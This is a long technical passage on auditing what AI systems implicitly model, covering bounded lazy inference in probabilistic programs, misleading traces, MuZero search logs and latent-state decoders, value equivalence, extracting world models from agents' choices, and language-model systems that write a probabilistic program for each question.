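Even if a query finishes in every run, there may be no limit on how much of the model a run could need to evaluate. Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs would then never finish. Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming*, avoid this by building the model only to a fixed depth and tracking how much probability lies beyond it.

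The method starts from the query and expands the variables the query depends on, down to a chosen depth. Variables beyond that depth get a value written as a star, which stands for the unknown result of the rest of the computation. The method then builds tables that relate each variable to the ones it depends on, and runs a standard inference algorithm on the tables as if the star were an ordinary value. Finally, it turns the star's share of the probability into a margin of uncertainty around the answer. The star affects only the cases that need the unexplored computation. For example, if a program returns "true" when a test succeeds and otherwise runs an unexplored computation, the star has no effect on the cases in which the test succeeds.

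Suppose a simple model returns true with probability 1/2, false with probability 1/4, and otherwise the answer of a new copy of itself. At depth one, "true" has a probability of at least 0.5. The star, which stands for the unexplored copy, has the remaining 0.25. All of that could turn out to be true, so the upper bound is 0.75. At depth two, the copy adds 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to "true" and leaves 0.0625 unexplored, so the bounds are 0.625 and 0.6875. Each further level divides the gap by four, and at depth five the bounds are about 0.6660 and 0.6670. They converge to 2/3, because the probability *p* of "true" must satisfy *p* = 1/2 + *p*/4.

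Observations make the calculation harder. Pfeffer and colleagues use a program that builds a random list. At each step it stops with probability 0.5, adds the letter *a* with probability 0.3, or adds *b* with probability 0.2. After two steps there are seven cases:

| First two steps | Probability | Contains *a*? | Contains *b*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.50 | No | No |
| *a*, then stop | 0.15 | Yes | No |
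| *a*, *a* | 0.09 | Yes | Unknown |
| *a*, *b* | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| *b*, then stop | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| *b*, *a* | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| *b*, *b* | 0.04 | Unknown | Yes |

With no observations, the probability that the list contains *b* is between 0.26 and 0.35. Suppose we then learn that the list contains *a*. The cases that certainly contain both letters have a total probability of 0.12, the case with *a* and no *b* has 0.15, and the undecided cases have 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.40, which is the upper bound on the probability of the observation. The probability of *b* is then at least 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30, and the probability of no *b* is at least 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375, so the probability of *b* is at most 0.625. The gap between the bounds grows from 0.09 to 0.325, partly because the computer hasn't yet determined whether *a* appears in the case that starts with two *b*s. As the depth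 grows, the bounds approach the exact probabilities, which are 2/7 (about 0.286) before the observation and 3/7 (about 0.429) after it.

Pfeffer and colleagues prove that going deeper never loosens the bounds, as long as it adds no new observations and the algorithm applied to the tables is exact. They tested the method on a model in which a hidden state moves up and down among 15 positions and gives off an ambiguous signal at each step. They asked which end the state would reach first, given the first ten signals. At depth 40, the bounds were 0.0072 apart after less than a second of computing. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, still had an error of 0.047 after about an hour.

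### Faster exact answers and better samples

Lazy evaluation can also produce exact answers with much less computation. Castellan and Paquet developed their interpreter for a botanical database that stores each species as a probabilistic program. Its entry for pilewort describes a single yellow flower with 7 to 12 petals, each number equally likely. Another program translates such entries for readers who aren't botanists. Immediate evaluation runs the translation six times, once for each number of petals, although it does the same thing every time. Ten more traits with two possible values each would raise the count to 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 runs, and the database has nearly a thousand traits. A lazy interpreter runs the translation once and passes the undecided number of petals through.

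*Stochastic Lazy Knowledge Compilation for Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Bowers, Lew and colleagues, 2025) combines lazy evaluation with knowledge compilation, one of the best methods for exact inference. Knowledge compilation turns a program's random choices into a compact diagram for calculating probabilities. The lazy version leaves out choices that can't affect the query. In the paper's benchmarks, it was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than the leading alternatives. The paper also uses lazy evaluation to divide a program's choices into smaller problems, which a sampling method then solves in sequence.

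Their language is called Pluck, and an example on its website, Pluck's *Probabilistic Programming with Lazy Inference*, is small enough to check by hand. A program builds a random tree. With probability 0.6 it produces a leaf and stops, and otherwise it produces a node with a random number as its label and two more random trees below it. The tree can be any size, yet Pluck calculates that the probability of fewer than four nodes is 0.855. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three nodes are 0.6, 0.144, 0.069 and 0.041, which add up to 0.855 before rounding. The calculation leaves out the labels because the query doesn't depend on them.

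Many models contain continuous quantities such as positions or durations, for which the computer usually has to draw samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used sampling method, treats the current values of the model's variables as the position of a moving particle, uses the slope of the likelihood to steer the particle towards plausible values, and then accepts or rejects its final position. An infinite model has infinitely many directions in which to calculate a slope. *LazyHMC* (Crăciun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proves for a core programming language that the slope is zero in all but finitely many of them. It also arranges the accept-or-reject calculation, which formally multiplies infinitely many terms, so that all but finitely many cancel.

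In one test by Crăciun and colleagues, a walker starts up to 3 units from home and takes random steps of up to 1 unit in either direction. The walker stops after reaching home or exceeding a limit on the total distance walked. The task is to infer where the walker started, given that they had covered about 1.1 units when they stopped. The program describes an endless walk, but each run needs only the steps before the walker stops. LazyHMC sampled successfully from the distribution of starting points and explored it more efficiently than LazyPPL's earlier sampler, which doesn't use slopes. Other tests included grouping data into an unknown number of clusters. Crăciun and colleagues note that models like these have no standard benchmark suite, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to other programs.

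### Where the reading fails

A lazy program can skip unused random choices, but it can't skip observations. An observation changes the weight of a run according to how well the run fits the evidence, so skipping one changes the odds of everything else. Suppose we add to the Poisson program the observation that no gap is ever longer than 10. Each gap satisfies this condition with probability about 0.99995, and the first thousand all satisfy it in about 96% of runs. But the process has infinitely many gaps, so some gap is certain to fail, and every run should be rejected. A computer that checked only the gaps a query used would accept almost every run.

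Dash and colleagues prove that no general method can repair this. They attach an observation to every entry of an infinite stream, and the observation at entry *n* rules out the run if some chosen computer program has halted within *n* steps. The query needs only the stream's first entry, which is always 42. But deciding whether the run counts requires deciding whether the chosen program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. LazyPPL therefore gives distributions one type and models with observations another, and only distributions can be lazy. Crăciun and colleagues don't consider this a real limitation, because no probabilistic language could finish checking infinitely many observations. The types also show an auditor which parts of a program are safe to leave uncomputed.

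Some queries never finish even without observations. Pfeffer and colleagues give the example of a function that just calls itself and returns the result. Its bounds stay at 0 and 1 however deep the expansion goes, because nothing in the program makes either answer more likely.

A less obvious case arises if we change the probability of a leaf in Pluck's tree program from 0.6 to 0.4. The probability *f* that the tree is finite then satisfies *f* = 0.4 + 0.6*f*². The relevant solution is 2/3, so the tree goes on forever with probability 1/3. The probability of fewer than four nodes still has an exact value, about 0.570, because a computer can stop counting at four. But if the query is whether the number of nodes is even, the bounds always stay at least 1/3 apart. An auditor should report that 1/3 as the probability that the program has no answer, and shouldn't divide it between "even" and "odd".

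Approximate inference causes a different kind of failure, in which the computer outputs a probability other than the one the program implies. Pfeffer and colleagues tested a random grammar that can produce infinitely long strings, asking how likely a string containing "a" was to also contain "de". After 100 seconds, a common sampling method estimated 0.001, well outside the bounds from their own method, and the sampler eventually ran out of memory. Samplers also easily miss rare events. Pluck computed one exact probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³, for which a simple sampler would need about nine trillion relevant samples to expect a single case.

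If a system acts on the sampler's estimate, the auditor has to report both that estimate and the value implied by the model in the program's text. The estimate guides the system's decisions, so the boundary that the auditor records before the first query should include the inference method, its settings and its time limit.

### What a trace leaves out

One of LazyPPL's samplers inspects the computer's memory and lists the random choices that a run has evaluated, without causing it to evaluate any more. This list, or trace, shows exactly which parts of the model the run has built. It contains only the choices needed to answer the query, so it can seriously mislead an auditor who treats it as a record of what the program believes.

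Kiselyov and Shan (2012), in *Monolingual Probabilistic Programming Using Generalized Coroutines*, describe a small model that shows why. The sky is cloudy half the time. It rains with probability 0.8 when it is cloudy and 0.2 otherwise, and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.1 when it is cloudy and 0.5 otherwise. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass with probability 0.9, and rain wets the roof with probability 0.7. The query is whether it rained, given that the grass is wet.

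The model implies that the answer is yes with probability about 0.708, and that the roof is wet with probability 0.7 × 0.708, or about 0.496. But the query doesn't depend on the roof, so the lazy version of the program never evaluates whether the roof is wet, and the roof doesn't appear in any trace.

The sprinkler is more troublesome because it appears in only some traces. The program checks whether rain wetted the grass, and checks the sprinkler only if rain did not. The query discards every run in which the grass stays dry, so a run that checks the sprinkler survives only if the sprinkler was on. In the traces of the surviving runs, the sprinkler appears about 30% of the time and is always on. But according to the program's text, the probability that the sprinkler was on given wet grass is about 0.43, because it would also have been on in about 18% of the other 70% of runs, where the program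 didn't check it. An auditor who counted only the traces that include the sprinkler might wrongly conclude that the program gives this a probability of 1.

To get the right figure, the auditor has to query the program about the sprinkler directly, given that the grass is wet. The auditor can do this because the program remains available after the run ends, unlike one that a language model writes for a single question and then discards.

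## Auditing a planner that uses a learned model

An auditor can query the sprinkler program's "sprinkler" variable by name, but a model that a planner has learned for itself has no such names. It is a neural network that turns one list of numbers into another, and the auditor has to work out what the numbers stand for, if they stand for anything.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the reference design. MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero had been given the rules. It also set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games.

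### How MuZero builds its search tree

MuZero consists of three functions, which its designers trained together as one neural network:

- The representation function takes recent observations, such as the last few board positions, and produces a latent state, which is a list of numbers that stands in for the position.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action, and produces the next latent state and a predicted reward.
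- The prediction function takes a latent state and produces a probability for each action, called the policy prior, and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come.

MuZero simulates three moves ahead by applying the representation function once and the dynamics function three times, without using a real board between steps.

MuZero chooses which futures to imagine by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the present position and moves down the tree built so far, at each point taking the action with the highest score:

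score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* ÷ (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value the search has found beneath the action, *P* is the action's prior, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *T* is the total number of tries across all actions at that point. *c* starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly. When a simulation reaches an action the search has never tried, the dynamics function computes one new latent state, the prediction function evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. Later simulations look up the stored state instead of computing it again.

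The tree is therefore lazy and memoized, but only within a single search. Each simulation adds at most one new state, and Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. There are about 130,000 ways to place the first two stones on a full-sized Go board, so 800 simulations reach fewer than 1% of them.

Training determines what the latent states have to contain. MuZero takes a recorded position, unrolls its model for five steps using the actions that were played, and compares its predictions with three targets: the rewards that followed, the eventual result (or, in Atari, an estimate based on the next several rewards), and the actions that the search favoured. Another term keeps the network's weights small. None of these losses compares a latent state with an observation or with the true state of the game. As Schrittwieser and colleagues explain,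 the agent can invent its own version of the game's rules, as long as it helps the agent plan accurately.

Many later planners kept this design. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) lists versions for simulated physics, environments with chance events, and practical tasks such as video compression. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still covers MuZero among the main model-based methods. EfficientZero (2021) added a loss that pulls each unrolled latent state towards the one computed from the observation that actually followed, and Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search (2025) adopted similar extra losses. The Dreamer agents instead use models that learn to reconstruct observations, and they train a policy on imagined episodes rather than searching before each move. An auditor should find out which losses a planner was trained with, because these determine how closely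 its latent states have to follow its observations.

### Two models that give the same values

MuZero's losses reward correct values, whether or not the imagined future is correct. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give a formal account of what such a model has to get right. Take a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function *v* that gives every state a number. The Bellman update of *v* is what the agent can expect from following π for one step and then collecting *v*:

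T_π *v*(*s*) = the expected value of *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S′*)

Here *A* is the action π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *S′* is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Using a learned model's predicted rewards and next states instead gives the model's update, T̃_π *v*. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions if T̃_π *v* = T_π *v* at every state for every policy π and function *v* in those sets.

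Suppose an agent stands in a corridor and its only policy is to walk forward, which earns no immediate reward. Model A predicts that the agent will enter a red room, and model B predicts a blue one. The only function in the set assigns both rooms a value of 3, and the discount is 0.9. Both models therefore give the corridor a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, as does any model that sometimes predicts red and sometimes blue.

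If we add a second function that rates the red room at 3 and the blue room at 5, model A still gives 2.7, but model B gives 4.5, and a model that predicts blue with probability *q* gives 2.7 + 1.8*q*. If the corridor really leads to the red room, only model A remains value equivalent. In general, adding policies and functions shrinks the class of equivalent models, until only a perfect model is left.

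Grimm and colleagues also define a looser relation, proper value equivalence, which requires only that the model get each policy's long-run value right. Many inaccurate models can meet this condition even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them still yields the best policy. For example, if room colours never affect reward, the model can predict any colours. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training can be understood as reducing an upper bound on the error in this looser sense. So perfect play is not evidence that the planner has an implied belief about which room comes next.

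### Logging the search

The audit has to start while the planner is running, because MuZero normally discards its tree after choosing a move. For each action at each point in the tree, MuZero stores the number of visits, the average value, the prior, the predicted reward and the next latent state. The auditor should save all five, along with the network's version, the number of simulations and any random noise added to the priors.

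Suppose a delivery robot uses a MuZero-style planner with 50 simulations per decision, and its values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. One log might begin like this:

| Action | Prior | Visits | Average value | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.60 | 34 | 0.71 | 68% |
| Slow down | 0.30 | 14 | 0.66 | 28% |
| Turn back | 0.09 | 2 | 0.55 | 4% |
| Stop | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

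The zero in the value column for "stop" is the number the search starts with, and the search has computed nothing about stopping. An auditor who read the zero as an estimate would wrongly report that the planner predicts a very bad outcome from stopping.

The last column gives the odds if the planner picks actions in proportion to their visits. In its training runs, MuZero first raises each visit count to the power 1/temperature, where temperature is an adjustable setting. At a temperature of 1 the odds match the table, but at 0.25 the robot continues about 97% of the time. The same tree can therefore lead to a nearly settled decision or to a constructed answer, and an auditor can't tell which unless the log includes the temperature.

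Some entries in a log describe things that can't happen. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the present position, and its search can continue past the end of a game. Guei and colleagues examined a search in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and found imagined moves onto occupied points. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The planner's values still favoured Black there, and across 500 games its values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end. Such branches do little harm to play, but an auditor who knows the rules should mark them before treating anything in the tree as a forecast.

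### Decoding the latent states

The log contains latent states, but the auditor can't read them directly. A decoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct the observation that a latent state corresponds to. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero networks with decoders on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They unrolled each model for up to 20 steps along real games and compared the decoded observations with the actual ones.

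In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects, and the Breakout decoder left out the ball even without unrolling. Over whole Atari games, the decoded pictures followed the real ones when the model unrolled from five steps earlier, the same number of steps used in training, but diverged from them when it unrolled from the start of the game.

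The planners still played well. Compared with a baseline of 400 simulations per move, larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. Play got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, but only once the search reached thousands of simulations.

Guei and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If four imagined positions have value errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, the average size of the errors is 0.2, but they cancel out when the four values are averaged. In Go, averaging over many steps reduced the error substantially. They also argue that a search can converge on the best move as long as the average error shrinks to zero. That condition fits their results for Go better than those for Gomoku, where the average error levelled off at around 0.2. Part of the explanation may be that an error that raises the value of every move equally doesn't change how the moves rank,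 but their measurements are not enough to tell.

A decoder can also add detail that the planner lacks. Suppose a building has many corridors like the one above, 80% leading to red rooms and 20% to blue, and the planner computes the same latent state for both kinds of room because both are worth 3. A decoder trained on this building will learn to output "red" and will be right 80% of the time. It would be just as accurate without the latent state, because its output depends only on the frequencies in its training data. If the decoder produces an image and is trained to minimize squared error, it will produce a room in a blend of 80% red and 20% blue, a color that no room in the building has and that the planner doesn't represent.

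The auditor should therefore train a second decoder that never sees the latent state, and report only how much the real decoder improves on it. In this example the improvement is zero. For unrolled states, the comparison is fairer if the second decoder gets the starting observation and the list of imagined actions. If that decoder can work out the result from those, the picture may again come more from the decoder than from the planner's model.

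Training the decoder together with the planner is also a problem, because it pushes the latent states to hold whatever the decoder needs. Guei and colleagues trained theirs this way. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, while game scores showed no clear trend. The pictures show what a network can hold when trained to be decodable, and an ordinary MuZero network may hold less. To audit a finished planner, it is better to freeze its weights before training the decoder.

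Even a decoder that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use also requires that the planner use it. If the auditor edits a latent state until the decoder's output changes from "red" to "blue", and a new search gives the same priors, values and action, the colour played no part in the decision.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar policies

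A learned model may be accurate about the actions its planner usually takes and wrong about others. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They ran the same sequence of actions from the same state in the real environment and in the learned model. The value prediction error is the difference between the two totals of discounted reward.

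In Cart Pole the agent earns 1 point for every step until the pole falls. Suppose the model predicts that the pole will stay up for eight steps, but it falls after five. With the discount of 0.997 that He and colleagues used, the predicted total is 7.92 and the true total is 4.97, so the error is 2.95.

When the agents followed their usual policies, the models' errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) that the models were unrolled for in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data. The researchers then tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 from each state, since there are two actions) and every sequence of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error tended to be.

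They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate when evaluating the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so searching harder with an early model might not reveal that those policies were better.

To test how much the policy prior helped, He and colleagues gave every action equal probability and replaced the value estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than search with the true rules. In Cart Pole they also measured the model's errors along the imagined paths, and found them smaller when the prior guided the search, because the prior kept the search in places where the model was accurate.

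All three environments are small and have no chance events, and He and colleagues warn that planners with extra training losses may behave differently. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on the actual planner. The policies to try include random play, saved versions from earlier in training, and the actions an operator would want in an emergency. Trying them requires the real environment or a trustworthy simulator, because records of past behaviour contain few of the action sequences the planner tends to avoid.

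### Listing the branches never visited

Once the auditor has the log and the measured errors, they can list what each search left out. The list should include every available action that received no visits, both at the first step and at later steps along the most visited lines. It should also flag actions with only one or two visits, since their averages are based on very little data.

The robot's log has one such entry at the first step, "stop". With a prior of 0.01 and no visits, its score after 50 simulations is 0.01 × 1.25 × √50, or about 0.09, while every other action scores above 0.8. If the other averages held steady, the search would first try stopping after roughly 2,800 simulations. The robot's designers might want to know that the search never tries stopping in this situation, and they couldn't learn this from the chosen action or the values of the visited branches.

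The auditor can unroll the model through "stop" and read off the value. Suppose the result is 0.80, higher than the 0.71 for continuing. That number is an implied belief of the network, but He's agents made their largest errors on this sort of branch. If the earlier test found typical errors of 0.3 for sequences this unlikely, the 0.80 can't show whether the robot would do better to stop. The report should give the 0.80 with the 0.3 beside it, and state that the planner's search had computed neither figure when it made the decision.

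### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Most of this audit requires access to the planner's weights and memory and assumes there is a separate model to inspect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this claim and showed how to extract the model from the agent's choices alone.

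Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully, takes a goal as an input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

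If *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and *n* is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* that satisfies:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent always achieves the best possible chance of success, a transition probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.10 at depth 51. This error bound widens to 0.14 with a failure rate of one half, and narrows to 0.05 at depth 201 with no failures. The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. At depth 51, the bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a very capable agent's choices may reveal little about unlikely accidents.

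The auditor extracts the model by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent can either press the left button and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then have it open more than *r* times. Its first press shows which outcome it is aiming for. When *r* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a perfect agent presses right. When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 0.62, so the agent presses left. From this switch, the auditor can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and can narrow the range by using more pushes.

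Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more so as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it pursues those outcomes perfectly.

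*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem also holds, with a looser bound, for agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent that always flipped a coin between the two buttons would qualify, and its choices would carry no information about the door. The result also extends to agents that can't fully observe the state. This is less surprising given that the goals in the proof still refer to the true state, and that after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without its choices revealing the hidden state.

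The method can't be applied to MuZero as it stands, because MuZero pursues one built-in reward and doesn't take a goal as input. The method suits agents that follow instructions, and it needs no decoder. Richens and colleagues point out that methods which train a probe on an agent's internal states leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together. Their algorithm uses only the agent's choices, although the auditor still has to supply the list of states and actions.

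### Whether the agent has the recovered model

Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. An auditor who recovers the figure of 0.7 for the door therefore can't conclude from the theorem alone that the agent believes the door opens 70% of the time.

A simple agent could make all eleven choices correctly using a table with one row for each value of *r* from 0 to 10, marked "right" in the rows up to 6 and "left" in the rest, and a fixed routine for walking to the door and pushing it. The auditor can recover the door's probability from this agent, but no part of the agent stores that probability or computes anything with it. The auditor's algorithm calculates it, so whether the result counts as an implied belief depends on whether the auditor includes that algorithm within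 the system's boundary.

No table could cover every goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a truly general agent must compress them somehow, and a stored transition model would be an efficient way to do it. This is a good reason to expect such a model in a general agent. But the proof uses only a small set of goals, about as many as the depth, and a table can easily cover those. Extracting a model therefore does not show that the agent is general enough for the compression argument to apply.

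The theorem also recovers the true probabilities, whereas an auditor usually wants the probabilities in the agent's model. Suppose an agent plans perfectly from a model in which the door opens 40% of the time. It will switch buttons between *r* = 3 and *r* = 4. When *r* is 4 it will press left, which gives it a 5% chance of success instead of 95%, so it fails the theorem's test of competence. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm would still recover something close to 0.4 if the auditor assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model. But that assumes the agent has a model, which is what the auditor wanted to find out.

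A better test is to change the world and see whether the agent changes its choices for goals it hasn't practised. The auditor could adjust the door so that it opens 40% of the time, let the agent practise one goal that involves it, and then offer other goals that depend on the same door. An agent that plans from a stored transition model should change its choices for all of them, while the agent with the table will change only the row it practised. If its choices for the other goals stay the same, the agent may still have a model and just be slow to learn, but a consistent change across those goals would be hard to explain without one.

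## Auditing a system that writes a new model for each question

MuZero plans every move with the same learned model. Other systems write a new model for each question, so until the question arrives there is no model to inspect, and even its variables haven't been chosen. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a Model Synthesis Architecture. The paper proposes it as a theory of how people reason about unfamiliar situations, and presents a working version built from a language model and a probabilistic programming language.

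The language model and the probabilistic program make up for each other's weaknesses. The language model can bring up almost any relevant fact but often combines evidence badly, while the program combines evidence consistently but only for the variables it includes. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), language models stated probabilities directly for 30 scenarios. For almost every pairing of a model with a law of probability, the model broke that law in more than half of the scenarios.

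### From a question to a program

Suppose we tell the system that Fey and Ollie lost the first canoe race to Lane and Jamie, and ask how much effort Fey put into the second race. The system of Wong and colleagues takes four steps:

1. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, translates the observations and the question into code. The first race becomes a condition that a function called "lost" is true of these two teams. Nobody has defined "lost" yet.
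2. The language model retrieves background knowledge. It describes in ordinary English which variables matter and how they relate (stronger athletes tend to row faster, for example), and lists which variables depend on which. It writes eight such descriptions, scores them, and keeps the best.
3. From that description, the language model writes a probabilistic program that defines "lost" and everything else the code refers to. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns answers.
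4. The system runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and reads Fey's effort from the runs that remain.

Let *K* be all the background knowledge the system could draw on and τ the problem. The ideal answer is P(*A* | τ, *K*), but the system computes P(*A* | *M*), where *M* is the program it has just written. Even if the inference in the last step is flawless, the answer can be bad, because no step tests whether *M* describes the situation well. The language model scores its own descriptions, and the only requirement for the program is that it runs.

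### How closely the answers match people's

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort (or shooting accuracy) in particular matches, and the results of future matches. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale, which let them show how unsure they were.

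In the first experiment, 78 people read a full explanation of how strength and effort produce results. In the second, 80 people read a brief version that omitted most of this. In the third, 20 people invented new facts, such as a pulled shoulder or an energy drink, and another 20 answered questions about nine stories that each included one of these facts. The system wrote ten programs per story to simulate ten participants. Wong and colleagues compared it with programs they had written by hand for the first two experiments, and with the same language model answering directly or after reasoning in words. The version that reasons in words is an ablation, a test with one component removed, because it does a similar amount of language processing but never runs a program.

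In all three experiments, the programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. The language model on its own did about as well in biathlon, worse in canoe racing, and much worse in the third experiment. It tended to overreact to surprises. In one canoe story, an athlete's team usually lost to one rival but beat her once. People rated the athlete weak, while the language model on its own rated the athlete strong.

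*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) reports overall R² scores for sports stories of this kind. R² is 1 when a system's average answers line up perfectly with people's. The programs from Wong and colleagues score 0.769, and a small language model scores 0.509. After Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on answers computed by thousands of similar programs, it scored 0.775 without writing any programs. An auditor therefore can't tell from humanlike answers whether a system builds a model for each question.

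The advantage over language models alone may also have shrunk. Wong and colleagues did not test the leading reasoning models, and their evidence that the separate steps help is informal. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that reasoned before answering updated their probabilities much more accurately in a game of twenty questions.

### Adding objects while the simulation runs

Wong and colleagues' system finalizes its list of variables before inference begins. People may instead add objects to a mental model while they are simulating, as Tony Chen and colleagues propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*.

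Given a picture of a ball about to fall through a field of obstacles, the model of Chen and colleagues starts with only the ball and the floor. It moves the imagined ball one step, with some random error, and checks the part of the picture around the ball's new position. If it finds an obstacle there, it adds the obstacle and continues. It may later remove obstacles it no longer needs. For a maze, it plans a route as if most walls were absent, follows the route until the next step would hit a wall, adds that wall, and plans again.

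According to an earlier theory, people choose a simplified picture of a problem based on its value for planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call this value-guided construal in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. The ideal planner keeps the objects that improve its plan enough to justify the effort of representing them. Their companion article gives the example of a maze with three obstacles. Removing obstacle A would open a better route, so A belongs in the picture, while removing B or C would change nothing. Chen and colleagues object that working out an object's exact value requires simulating the full scene, which takes more work than including every object from the start.

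They compared the just-in-time model with value-guided construal on data from nine maze experiments by Ho and colleagues. In two of these, the walls stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model's predictions of which walls people would uncover had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what they did, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. On a memory test, the two theories did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

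Chen and colleagues then asked 220 people to predict where a falling ball would land, and tested their memory of the obstacles. The two theories again made similar predictions, which had correlations of 0.87 and 0.82 with memory. A further experiment with 50 people used obstacles on which the theories disagree. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that didn't affect where it landed, and had about a half chance of hitting others that did. People better remembered the obstacles the ball was certain to hit. Memory had a correlation of 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

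A scene's appearance doesn't explain these results. Chen and colleagues added teleporters to some scenes and swapped each entrance with its exit, which changed the ball's path but left the picture almost the same. People chose the right position for 69% of the obstacles that the ball hit, and did no better than chance on those it missed. A rival account, in which people rebuild the scene at the memory test from their predicted landing point, fitted the earlier ball experiment poorly (correlation 0.58).

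The certain hits suggest that reading a system's memory after it has answered could mislead an auditor. If the system builds its model in this way, the objects left in memory are those its simulation met, and some of them may not have influenced the answer. To find out whether an object did, the auditor has to remove it and run the simulation again.

The tasks also suited this method unusually well. Nothing moved except the ball or the player, objects mattered only at close range, and the whole scene stayed in view. When the simulation reached a wall that the model had left out, the mistake was visible in the picture. A program about a canoe race has no picture to check against, so inference can finish without any sign that a variable is missing. Systems that work from video can do better. *Asking the World* (2026) describes one that builds a runnable physical model for each question and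 revises it using feedback. On "what if" questions about videos of colliding objects, even a version that never revised its model scored 61 percentage points higher than a version without a model.

### What the program leaves out

If the retrieval step doesn't bring up injuries, the resulting program gives injury no probability at all, rather than a low one, and no amount of evidence can change that. Retrieval therefore limits which possibilities the system can take into account while it answers the question.

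The translation into code can lose information too. Wong and colleagues gave the system a sentence saying that Kay had slept too little and could barely stay awake during the race. One run encoded both facts, and another encoded only the lack of sleep. Definitions can also rule out beliefs in ways that are easy to overlook. One of the canoe programs defines an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength are both below certain thresholds. Given that Quinn is a newcomer, the program assigns probability 1 to Quinn being weak, because its definition rules out strong beginners.

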